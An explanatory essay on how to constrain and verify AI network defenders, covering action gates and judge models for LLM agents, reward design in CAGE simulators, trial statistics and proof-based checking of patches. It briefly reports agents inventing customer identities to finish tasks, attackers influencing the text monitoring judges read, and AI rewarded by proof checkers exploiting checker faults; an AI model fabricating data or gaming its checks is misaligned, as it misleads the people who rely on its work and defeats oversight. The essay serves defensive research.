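A gate on a network defender's actions cannot enforce every prohibition. Ray's theorem concerns the agent's own actions, so nothing happens while the gate blocks them, but on a network the attacker keeps acting. A gate can enforce "never isolate the database during a backup", but it cannot enforce "the database and its backup are never both compromised", because an attacker may break that rule while the agent does nothing. Deadlines raise the same problem. "Reconnect within ten minutes" is a safety property, but blocking actions does not stop the ten minutes from passing.

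A rule language can also become too expressive to analyse. Engineers need to check whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since rules that cannot are probably a mistake. Ray shows that no program can decide this in general once the language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. A program can decide it, though possibly slowly, for a restricted language whose counters only go up and are compared only with fixed numbers. "At most three isolations per subnet per day" fits the restricted language if a trusted clock supplies the date. Counting the machines currently isolated requires a counter that can also go down, which the restricted language lacks.

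### Rules that depend on judgement or history

The theorem assumes that the gate gets a correct answer to every factual question in its rules. Some rules, such as "block only malicious processes", require a judgement, and the judge is often another language model. The risk of a missed violation accumulates over a run, as does the risk that some shields tolerate at each step. If a judge has an independent 2 per cent chance of missing each violation, it has about a 64 per cent chance of letting through at least one of 50 attempted violations. Judges also miss more violations when an attacker can influence the text they read.

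A stricter gate misses fewer attacks but blocks more legitimate work. Ray ran a small language-model agent through 949 episodes with and without a gate that could block its calls. A strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 per cent of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. A lighter gate blocked 12 per cent of calls and cut successful attacks to 30, which could be due to chance. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lighter gate and 22 succeeded only with it. A refusal changes what the agent does next, so an operator cannot predict a gate's effect by replaying old logs through it.

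Other rules depend on earlier events, so they can be checked only if the log records those events. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs through a temporal-logic monitor. Their five rules prohibited risky actions, such as deletions and payments, without earlier approval. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks on one benchmark, but also 29.3 per cent of the harmless runs. The benchmark's logs contain no approvals, so the rule against unapproved deletions flagged every deletion. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work consists largely of payments, the rules flagged 79.2 per cent of harmless runs.

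Kekatos and colleagues conclude that temporal rules help when the log records a trustworthy history. A defender's log would therefore need to show who approved an isolation and whether a backup was running, and be kept where the attacker cannot forge entries.

### Safe actions and unfinished tasks

A checker can refuse every forbidden action and still leave the work undone. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, recommend a measure that counts both:

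safe success rate = tasks completed correctly without a violation ÷ all tasks.

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah (2026) tested two small open-weight models on customer-service tasks, with a checker that could refuse their actions. The checker caught up to 94 per cent of the forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely. They recovered from a refusal in at most 21 per cent of cases, and almost never in the more complex shop tasks. Many of the tasks they finished were unsafe, mainly because the agents made up customer identities.

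Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential single finding in their survey but give it their lowest certainty rating, because it rests on one study in a narrow field. They suggest that because models rarely encounter refusals in training, a refusal puts them in an unfamiliar situation where one error leads to another, but nobody has tested this explanation. If a model errs with probability ε per step, its errors over T steps could then grow in proportion to T²ε instead of Tε. With a 1 per cent error rate over 20 steps, Tε is 0.2 and T²ε is 4.

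The results for Agent-C suggest that a good checker need not have this effect. Kamath and colleagues used the same family of tasks, and their measure of utility also counts only tasks that the agent completes within the rules. With Agent-C, it rose from 71.8 to 75.2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent for GPT-5. These models are far more capable than Sah's, which probably accounts for much of the gap. But Agent-C also makes the model look for a permitted action straight after a refusal, and the VeriGuard experiments, which kept the model fixed, show how much the response to a violation matters:

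| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Stop only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Stop the call, explain and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

The agent can ignore an explanation if the action isn't also blocked, and it gets stuck if the action is blocked without an explanation. When the checker blocked the action and explained why, the agent completed slightly more tasks than it did with no attack and no checker (61.7 per cent).

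An unfinished task does more harm when the agent is a defender than when it is a shop assistant. In the four *PocketAgents* trials with a missing report, the checker worked as designed and no unauthorised action reached the network, but the attacker took over seven machines. Because the list of actions is short, an engineer could use a model of the network to compute in advance which actions keep the network defensible, and have the program take one of them whenever the language model fails to file a valid report. In the five-host network, that default could be to isolate the database. None of these four systems includes such a fallback, and adding one would again require a model of the network and the attacker.

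## The case for stating the goal as a reward and judging by trials

Every guarantee described so far holds only within a written model of the network and the attacker. Researchers who train defenders in simulators doubt that anyone can keep such a model correct. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) argue that attackers keep changing, so the models need constant updating, which often undermines proofs based on them. In *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, a paper from the research non-profit MITRE and the US National Security Agency, Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025) write the defender's goals in a formal planning language. But they consider it intractable to describe a realistic network that way, because defensive actions have uncertain results and the defender cannot observe everything those results depend on.

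The practical specification is a simulator, a list of actions and a reward. The agent trains in the simulator, then faces many more simulated attacks as a test. A simulator is also a model, but it only has to run, so nobody needs to list its states or reason about them. It can therefore include false alarms, users who open phishing emails, and networks that differ from one episode to the next.

### CAGE Challenge 4 as a specification

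TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, a public competition from 2024, is a widely used example. (TTCP is a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.) Five agents defend a military base that coordinates drone patrols. Four guard one zone each, and the fifth guards the headquarters. The attacker starts in a contractor's network, which no agent guards, and always keeps a foothold there.

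| Part of a specification | In CAGE Challenge 4 |
|---|---|
| States | Eight zones of 4 to 16 machines, drawn at random for each episode, with their services and whoever controls them |
| Observations | The mission phase, which zones are cut off and which should be, any suspicious process or connection on each machine, and short messages from other agents |
| Agent's actions | Monitor, analyse, deploy a decoy, remove malicious processes, restore, and block or allow traffic between zones; each takes one to five steps |
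| Attacker's actions | Find machines, break into them, gain administrator rights, and degrade or stop services, chosen with fixed probabilities |
| Transitions | The simulator's code |
| Objective function | Points lost when users cannot work, when they reach a compromised service, or when the attacker stops a service |
| Hard constraints | None |

An agent that guards a single zone receives 92 numbers at each step. The smallest possible network has 32 machines. If the attacker can have no, partial or full control of each machine, there are 3³² combinations, or nearly two quadrillion. Hsain and Almuhammadi's five-host game has 150,000 positions.

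The designers state the priorities of the mission through prices. An episode starts with a planning phase, then mission A becomes active, then mission B. These are some of the points lost per failure:

| Failure | Planning | Mission A | Mission B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user in Operational Zone A cannot work | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| The attacker stops a service in Operational Zone A | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| A user in Restricted Zone A cannot reach a service | 3 | 1 | 3 |
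| The attacker stops a service at headquarters | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Restoring a machine takes five steps, and its user cannot work in the meantime. In Operational Zone A, the penalty for this is up to 5 points during planning and up to 50 during mission A, so an agent that maximises its score has a reason to clean that zone before the mission begins.

A specification written as a program can still be wrong, however, and the agent learns from the code rather than the published rules. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the simulator also deducts one point for every Restore, which the published penalty tables omit. This deduction makes up 41.4 per cent of the points lost by KEEP, one of the two reference defenders for the challenge. The other, H-MARL Expert, scores about 51 points better than KEEP, and some 40 of those points come from the deduction. The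 simulator also discards, without an error message, any order to an agent that is still busy, and it deducts a point for a discarded Restore too. *CybORG++* (2024) had already identified a similar problem in the simulator for CAGE Challenge 2, where only some types of break-in reliably affected the defender's reward.

### Rewarding the outcome or pricing every step

The CAGE reward is dense, meaning the agent gains or loses points on most steps and the designer has to set a penalty for each kind of failure. A sparse reward adds or deducts points for only a few outcomes, so the designer has fewer values to get wrong, but the agent gets less guidance as it learns.

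Bates and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward in two simulators. They set up Yawning Titan as a line of 2 to 50 machines. The attacker tries to spread along the line on 90 per cent of steps, and every attempt succeeds. MiniCAGE is a corrected copy of CAGE Challenge 2, with 13 machines in three subnets and an attacker that takes the shortest path to a critical server. For each reward and configuration, they trained 25 agents and ran each agent through 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

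To compare agents trained on different rewards, Bates and colleagues counted the machines the attacker held at the worst moment of each step. The usual count, taken at the end of a step, misses any machine that the attacker takes and the defender restores before the step ends. The table gives the average and the worst 5 per cent of results. Lower figures are better.

| Reward | Points per step in Yawning Titan | Yawning Titan: average | Yawning Titan: worst 5% | MiniCAGE: average | MiniCAGE: worst 5% |
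|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if the attacker holds no machine | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse positive-negative | +1 if it holds none, −1 if it holds all | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if it holds all | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense negative | −1 for each machine it holds | 6.29 | 6.60 | – | – |
| Complex dense | The same, plus a price on each action | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

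In MiniCAGE, the negative sparse rewards instead subtract a point when the attacker disrupts the critical server, and the "complex dense" reward is the standard one from CAGE Challenge 2.

In Yawning Titan, the rewards for a clean network clearly work best. With 50 machines and the attacker moving first, all 25 agents trained on each of these rewards reached the best possible score, an average of 0.90 machines lost. No defender can do better, because the attacker takes a machine on 90 per cent of steps before the defender can respond. None of the agents trained on dense rewards reached that score, and they averaged 10 to 12.5 machines lost. Every episode starts with a clean network, so the learner receives the positive reward early and often. The sparse negative reward fails because the defender loses the whole network less often as it improves, and so has less and less to learn from.

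All the agents did much worse when the order of moves was random, which sometimes lets the attacker move twice in a row. With 50 machines, agents trained with the sparse positive-negative reward lost an average of 18, and those trained with the dense rewards lost 31 to 32. Bates and colleagues consider this the most realistic setting, since a real attacker does not take turns.

In MiniCAGE, the average number of machines lost hardly differs between the standard reward and the two rewards for a clean network, but the agents behave very differently. The standard reward subtracts 1 point for each restore and 0.1 points for each step a user machine is compromised, so restoring a user machine raises the total reward only if the machine would otherwise stay compromised for more than ten steps. The penalty is a full point per step for an enterprise machine, which is closer to the critical server.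 Agents trained on the standard reward restored enterprise machines 57 times per episode and user machines 16 times. Agents trained on the sparse positive reward restored enterprise machines 3 times and user machines 63 times, and so stopped most attacks earlier on the path to the critical server.

The results from Bates and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that sparse rewards give safer agents that also use disruptive actions sparingly. In MiniCAGE, agents trained on the sparse positive reward made 66 restores per episode, compared with 86 under the standard reward. But in Yawning Titan, with the attacker moving first, agents trained on either reward for a clean network restored a machine on every one of the 100 steps, compared with 81 to 88 steps under the dense rewards. Neither reward discouraged this, so an operator who objects would need to add a penalty or a hard constraint.

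The sparse agents protected the critical server less well in MiniCAGE, where the attacker disrupted it 0.03 times per episode under the standard reward, 0.28 times under the sparse positive reward and 2.56 times under the sparse positive-negative one. Bates and colleagues suggest that more tuning might fix this, or that the best way to protect the server may be to sacrifice enterprise machines, which they call untenable in practice. An operator whose mission depends on the server could reasonably accept that sacrifice. The measure Bates and colleagues use also reflects a choice about what matters, because it counts every machine equally.

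### Weights as an unstated policy

Most operators want to keep attackers out, keep services running and avoid needless interventions, all at once. Molina-Markham and colleagues train one agent on many such combinations. Each task is a pair (N, G), where N describes the network and how its users and attackers behave, and G is the defender's goal. They pair a goal that the agent either meets or misses with a quantity x that it should keep small, and list 43 such pairs. The reward is

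r = ½ e^(−x²) + ½ if the agent meets the goal, and

r = ½ e^(−x²) if it does not.

In several pairs, x is the share of steps on which the agent intervenes plus a penalty for poor service. Suppose the penalty is the share of failed connections. An agent that meets the goal and intervenes on 20 per cent of steps, with 30 per cent of connections failing, has x = 0.5 and earns about 0.89. An agent that meets the goal and intervenes on 5 per cent of steps, with 45 per cent of connections failing, earns the same, though few operators would call the two equally good. The formula also ranks any agent that meets the goal above every agent that misses it, however bad the service becomes.

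Another reward in the same paper expresses a different policy. Before rescaling, it adds 1 point for beating the attacker or subtracts 1 for losing, adds between −1 and 1 for quality of service, and subtracts up to 1 point for each type of disruptive action. Going from the best service to the worst therefore lowers the reward by 2 points, as much as losing to the attacker instead of winning. The phrase "balances security and service" could describe both rewards, but only the formulas show what an agent would give up under each.

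*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024) makes the related objection that a weighted sum fixes the trade-off in advance and the end user cannot change it. It instead tests agents that keep the objectives separate as they learn, and examines how well they can prioritise one over another.

Training on varied tasks can prepare an agent for unfamiliar attacks. In a 200-machine network, Molina-Markham and colleagues tested an agent trained this way on a denial-of-service attack, a type absent from its training. It outperformed an agent trained only on that attack. When there was no attack, though, agents trained on a single task kept the service running better.

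### How good the trials have been

The case for judging by trials depends on how well researchers run them. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that apply deep reinforcement learning to security, with two reviewers for each paper. They looked for 11 pitfalls and found an average of 5.8 per paper, including partial cases, and at least two in every paper.

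| Pitfall | Papers, fully | Papers, partly | Share with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence that training had settled | 28 | 19 | 71.2% |
| Missing settings for the learning algorithm | 21 | 24 | 68.2% |
| No analysis of variation between training runs | 38 | 6 | 66.7% |
| No allowance for what the agent cannot see | 20 | 20 | 60.6% |
| Unclear states, actions, transitions or reward | 4 | 35 | 59.1% |
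| No allowance for changing attackers or systems | 23 | 13 | 54.5% |
| Gains that may come from the set-up, not from learning | 15 | 18 | 50.0% |
| Weak justification for using reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 | 43.9% |
| Oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 | 40.9% |
| Model that does not fit the security task | 17 | 6 | 34.8% |
| Assumptions that a real system cannot meet | 10 | 9 | 28.8% |

Only seven of the papers are about autonomous network defence, and the review leaves out teams of agents like those in CAGE Challenge 4, so the percentages may not hold for network defenders. The most awkward figure for anyone who treats the simulator as the specification is that 59.1 per cent of the papers leave part of the simulator unclear.

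McFadden and colleagues also show in MiniCAGE that a defender can do much worse when the attacker changes. A defender trained against the attacker that takes the shortest path scored −19.0 against that attacker, where 0 is perfect, but −104.1 against one that tries to take over the whole network on the way. A defender trained on a mixture of both scored −40.2 and −79.2 respectively. Those scores are closer together, but each is worse than a defender trained against that attacker alone achieved.

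### What a run of successes proves

Suppose that a trial counts as a failure if the agent breaks a given rule, such as letting the attacker reach the critical server. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent, a tester needs enough trials that an agent with a 1 per cent failure rate would pass them all at most 5 per cent of the time:

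0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

That makes 299 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs 473 in total.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 44 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 459 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The best argument for trials is that the number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the network or on how the agent works inside. A set of 299 runs supports the same claim for 5 machines or 50,000, while each extra host multiplies the work of solving a safety game. But the CAGE leaderboard uses 100 episodes, and even 100 without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. The leaderboard also records only the average score, which cannot show how often the agent broke a particular rule.

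Reliable averages also need many episodes. Rice and colleagues estimate that a 100-episode average for KEEP has a standard error of 6.3 points, mostly because the agent chooses its actions partly at random. The top two entries on the leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, it would take about 1,400 episodes each to separate them with 95 per cent confidence. Scores vary even more between training runs. When Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times with a partly repaired version of its training program, the average scores ranged from −190 to −317, so one trained agent's score is a poor guide to the next one's.

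The calculation also assumes that the agent will face the same distribution of attacks in use as in the test, but a real attacker has no reason to follow that distribution. Suppose one kind of attack makes up 1 per cent of the trials and always succeeds, while the agent stops everything else. The measured failure rate will be about 1 per cent, but an intruder who discovers the weakness can succeed every time by using only that attack. Testing each kind of attack separately helps, but it requires 299 trials for each and gives no bound for attacks left out of the test.

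The official evaluation of CAGE Challenge 4 uses one type of attacker. Rice and colleagues kept the attacker's list of actions but changed how often it chose each one, and made it return more often to machines it already controlled. They set the new probabilities by hand, without searching for the most damaging ones. Against this modified attacker, KEEP's average score fell from −187 to −1,116 and H-MARL Expert's from −136 to −843.

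Supporters of trials can answer by making that search part of the test. Frazer-Nash (2024), an engineering consultancy, trains a new attacker against the current defender and measures how much better it does than the old attacker's tactics, a quantity called exploitability. In CAGE Challenge 2, further training of the defender cut exploitability from 39.52 to −12.50, meaning the new attacker found no improvement on the old tactics. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) repeats the process for both sides, adding each newly trained attacker and defender to a pool.

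If each new player were the best possible reply to the opposing pool, the process would end in an equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its strategy. Finding the best reply is intractable in a large network, so the method uses the replies that reinforcement learning finds. An attack found this way exposes a real weakness of the defender in the simulator, and developers can train the defender against it. If the search finds no attack, a better search might still find one.

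## The case for proving each defence instead of the agent that made it

An operator can get a stronger result than trials offer by requiring a proof about each defence instead of about the agent that made it. Engineers can examine many of a defensive agent's outputs before using them, including patches, firewall configurations and replacements for vulnerable components. Supporters of the fourth view want each of these to come with a proof, which a small trusted program checks before anything changes on the network. A valid proof is just as good when it comes from a language model that nobody understands, or even from one that an attacker controls. If the proof is invalid, the operator loses only the time it took to check.

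### Checking the defence, whoever made it

Suppose only the web server and the backup server may connect to the database. During an attack, an agent proposes a firewall rule that lets every machine in one subnet connect to any address, so that a repair server in that subnet can send out updates. The addresses, ports and protocol number of an ordinary internet packet take up 104 bits, so there are about 2 × 10³¹ combinations, far too many to test one at a time. An SMT solver treats the bits as unknowns and looks for a packet that would reach the database from any machine other than the two allowed. It finds one immediately, because the repair server could now send such a packet, and the operator rejects the change. If the agent narrows the rule and the solver proves that no such packet exists, the operator can accept the change without asking why the agent proposed it.

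The idea is older than today's AI. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee proposed "proof-carrying code", in which a program from an untrusted source comes with a proof that it obeys the receiving machine's rules. The claim to prove has the form

for every input x, c(x) satisfies φ,

where c is the component or configuration and φ is a condition on its behaviour.

The claim about a whole defender, D ∥ N ∥ A ⊨ φ, needed a model A of the attacker. A proof about a component covers every input instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives the example of a server for SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to machines remotely. The attacker may send any bytes, so nobody has to estimate which bytes are likely. This partly answers Bates and colleagues' objection that attackers keep changing, because a new attack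 on the SSH server's code is another input, which the proof already covers.

Proving each defence suits AI because finding a proof can require an enormous search, while checking one is mechanical. In ARIA's words, "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The operator still has to trust the condition φ, the checking program, and any hardware and software the proof assumes works correctly. The checker is a likely weak point, because training that rewards an AI whenever a proof passes also rewards it for exploiting faults in the checker. ARIA therefore lists proof checkers among the programs it wants verified.

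### From gatekeepers for AI to verified components

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar approach for advanced AI systems in general. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. A network defender needs much the same parts, but its world model only has to cover a network.

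David Dalrymple was also directing ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which set out a related plan in *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024). People and advanced AI would together build a "gatekeeper", an AI that understands the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits. ARIA intended to try this on problems such as running energy networks and clinical trials. It also hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only with a gatekeeper.

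ARIA gave up this plan in stages. It first stopped choosing a team for the programme's machine-learning work, for which it had earmarked £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, Dalrymple explained that each new frontier model had been more capable than he expected, and that he thought many of the abilities ARIA wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA then moved its demonstrations from physical systems to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might stay out of public hands. Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

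Both developments weaken the case for a gatekeeper, which protects the public only if whoever runs a powerful AI agrees to put it behind one. An attacker with an openly available model will not agree to this, but a verified firewall protects its owner whatever model the attacker uses. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a firewall of this kind for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now run over the internet.

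Part of the older plan remains in the 2026 call. One of the call's example targets is a program that forces every output of an AI system through a fixed chain of checks. The proof would show that no output can bypass the chain, but not that the checks are right.

### Why attacks through code might favour the defender

An attacker usually needs only one way into a system, while the defender has to close them all. ARIA argues that this advantage comes from the way people build software now and that better methods could reverse it. The argument covers only what ARIA calls "pure cyber", attacks that consist of sending bits to code over a network or the wiring inside a machine. Such an attack succeeds by finding an input that drives the code into a state its designers did not intend. The code's possible behaviours are bounded and, in principle, engineers can describe them completely. If they also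 prove that the code stays within the behaviours they intended, no input can drive it into an unintended state.

This conclusion holds only for code that someone has specified and proved, down to the lowest layer the attacker can reach. A compiler bug can turn correct source code into a vulnerable program. Below the compiler is the processor's instruction set, which is often defined in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose, and below that are the circuits. ARIA wants proofs to extend through these layers because an attacker can still operate in any layer the proofs do not cover.

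ARIA excludes four kinds of attack from the argument: social engineering, which tricks people; misconfigured systems; supply-chain compromise, in which the attacker corrupts software before it reaches the user; and physical side channels, such as reading a secret from a chip's power use. It estimates that pure cyber attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of attacks, and that a robust solution would be worth a trillion pounds a year or more.

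That estimate is weaker than the argument it accompanies. It leaves out phishing, social engineering and supply-chain attacks but doesn't explicitly exclude misconfiguration, so part of the 30 to 40 per cent may fall outside the claim. It also rests on two industry reports about breaches, from Google Cloud and Verizon, and a share of breaches equals a share of costs only if break-ins through code do as much damage on average as other breaches. Attackers would also adapt. A gang that can no longer get in through server software may turn to phishing, in which case closing the first route saves less than attacks through it used to cost. ARIA still expects some benefit, because defenders could concentrate on the remaining routes and make a successful attack more expensive.

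### HACMS and the eight-week tests

The best evidence that verified software withstands real attackers comes from HACMS, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Its teams built verified flight-control software for aircraft, including a manned helicopter, and expert red teams could not break it (Ammann, 2026, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*). One verified component was seL4, a microkernel, which is the innermost part of an operating system and keeps the other programs apart.

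The red teams' failure is more informative than it would be for unproved software, because the proofs already covered every input to the verified code and the attackers were in effect testing the assumptions behind the proofs. But a vehicle's control software is small, and its engineers decide what runs alongside it, which is rarely true of an office network. Proving software correct is also slow, and seL4 alone took about 27 person-years. Ammann concedes that formal methods have remained a tool for specialists.

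ARIA is now paying for a test of whether AI can change that. It planned to fund three to six teams of builders with £20 million in total, including the cost of a red team, and has since announced eight projects with £22 million. According to ARIA, their targets range from software that contains AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. The call divides the work into eight-week cycles:

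- For six weeks, a team builds a component and proves that it meets a declared specification against declared threats.
- For one week, an independent red team tries to break the component. It can watch the builders' work from the start.
- In the last week, the builders study the red team's report and choose a harder target.

The schedule runs from September 2026 to the end of November 2027, enough time for at most eight cycles. A team that began on time finished its first cycle in late October 2026, but ARIA's programme page has no results yet.

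If the red team breaks a component, the theorem may still be true. ARIA names three other possible causes: an incomplete specification, an attack path missing from the threat model, or a fault in something the proof took for granted. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs, so outsiders will be able to work out the cause. If a component survives, the result will be harder to interpret, because the red team will have had six weeks to study the design but only one week to attack it.

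### How agents patch software now

The systems that competed in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found and patched flaws without proving anything about the patches. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered automated systems that combined AI with older tools for finding bugs. The systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source software, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the combined results:

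| | Semi-final, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% (54 of 63) |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% (43 of 63) |

DARPA in one place describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws found, but that share is 80 per cent. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11 of them. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. Patches ranged from one line to more than 300. The totals combine seven systems, so an operator running only one should expect fewer patches.

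AI models became much better at finding software flaws in 2026. ARIA cites 22 flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 found in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them severe. Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine.

Ammann argues that better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, but that defenders must also install the fixes. They have to fit them into maintenance schedules and old systems that cannot go offline, so a queue of patches builds up while the flaws stay open. Checking a proof for each patch would not shorten this queue. Ammann hopes to rule out whole classes of flaw in advance, so that fewer patches are needed.

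Organisations still have to install the verified component. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Its developers worked on it for ten years, but few organisations use it, partly because they would have to rewrite programs written for the popular OpenSSL library. ARIA therefore favours components that can replace existing ones without changes elsewhere.

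### Passing the tests and passing the proof

The organisers of DARPA's challenge accepted a patch if it stopped the input that triggered the flaw and the program still passed its tests. These checks can miss a faulty patch, as in the following example. A server holds a record of 1,000 bytes and sends whichever part a user requests. Each request gives a start and a length, both 32-bit whole numbers, which the server does not check. A tester finds that a request for 200 bytes starting at 900 also returns private data stored after the record. An agent proposes a patch that refuses any request where start + length exceeds 1,000.

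| Start | Length | True sum | Sum in 32 bits | First patch | Corrected patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 150 | 150 | Answers | Answers |
| 900 | 200 | 1,100 | 1,100 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 4,294,967,295 | 2 | 4,294,967,297 | 1 | Answers | Refuses |

The first patch passes both obvious tests but fails on the request in the last row. Because 32-bit addition wraps around to zero at 4,294,967,296, the server computes a sum of 1 and tries to read memory far outside the record. About one possible request in 4.3 million causes this failure. A tester choosing requests at random would need to try about 13 million for a 95 per cent chance of finding one, but an attacker who reads the patch can construct one directly.

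To accept the patch by proof, the operator must have shown that start + length is at most 1,000, in ordinary arithmetic, for every request the server answers. An SMT solver would reject the first patch and return a counterexample like the request in the last row. The corrected patch first refuses any request whose length exceeds 1,000, then any whose start exceeds 1,000 − length. The subtraction cannot go below zero because the first check has already refused any length above 1,000. Every answered request therefore has start ≤ 1,000 − length, so start + length is at most 1,000.

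Even this proof is not enough if the agent is untrusted. A patch that refuses every request would also have the proven property, as would one that corrects the check but adds a secret administrator password. A second condition excludes both patches: the new program must do exactly what the old one did on every input the old one handled safely. Neither condition requires a description of what the server is for. The conditions do not help if the intended behaviour is itself flawed, such as a login page designed to accept weak passwords, because the second condition would preserve the flaw.

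DARPA's results do not show how many of the 43 patches would pass such a check. But many flaws in real software are of the kind in this example. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70 per cent of security vulnerabilities to memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not. The rule against them is nearly the same for every program, so it takes little work to specify. Developers can also prevent most memory errors without proof, by rewriting the program in a memory-safe language.

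AI has begun to produce proofs about software that people use every day. In 2026 the organisation that develops Lean used general-purpose AI to port zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and to prove that

decompress(compress(f)) = f for every file f.

Ammann offers this as a sign that the approach is ready for real software. No finite set of tests could prove the equation, but it covers only files that the compressor produced. An attacker would send the decompressor a malformed file instead, and protection against that requires another theorem or the safety of the Lean language.

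### When the intruder is already inside

Patching a vulnerability does not remove an attacker who has already exploited it. A proof about a component also does not stop someone who logs in with a stolen password, and ARIA itself estimates that 60 to 70 per cent of attack costs arise outside pure cyber. In the five-host network, the forgotten VPN setting would still give the attacker its shortcut even if every host ran verified software, because the software would be correctly following a bad configuration.

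Response also has to be faster than patching. In the successful *PocketAgents* trials, the block came within 76 seconds of the first prompt, while DARPA's finalists took 45 minutes to submit a patch with no proof.

Even a carefully prepared network still needs a defender that can respond to attacks. In December 2026 Zorz reported, in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, that two OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the test, had hardened the network and planted no path for an attacker to find. Proofs could have blocked any steps that relied on flaws in code, but the network would have needed a defender to notice and act on any intrusion that used stolen credentials or careless settings.

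Proof can make such a defender's actions more dependable. One of ARIA's example targets is a controller for WireGuard, software that connects machines through encrypted tunnels. The controller sets which machines each one can reach and gives it the keys and routes to do so. Its proof would have to cover an attacker who controls one legitimate machine and keeps trying to use old settings after an administrator revokes that machine's access. An agent that isolates a compromised machine also depends on revoked access staying revoked. The five-host game assumes that isolation works, and a verified controller would give an operator better grounds for that assumption.

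The decision to isolate a machine could also come with a proof. The agent would have to show that the resulting position lies in the winning region. That region depends on what the attacker can do elsewhere on the network in the meantime, so unlike a proof about a component, this one needs a model of the network and the attacker.

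## Can the defender's goals and limits be written down correctly?

Every guarantee so far, from a winning region to a verified patch, is relative to a specification that people wrote. If the specification is wrong, the proof shows only that the defender will reliably do the wrong thing. The four views require different amounts of specification. An engineer who proves patches correct can accomplish a lot with a single rule against memory errors. Deriving a defender requires rules for the whole network. Training one on a reward requires a numerical value for each outcome that matters, and in the reward experiments, changing these values shifted the agents' effort from one group of machines to another. What we can expect from these methods therefore depends on whether people can say precisely what an organisation wants from its defence.

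### Defence as a political problem

Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in September 2026 that the defender's goals and limits mostly can't be written down correctly yet. His post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, builds on security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical, while "all defensive problems are political problems". An attacker needs to know things like whether an exploit exists for a given flaw, and can tell when the exploit works or the malware calls home. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the argument that defensive work often has no such sign of success. The defender also acts on the live systems it is protecting, where a patch can take down the VPN and a firewall rule can stop part of the business. Chismon concludes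 that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

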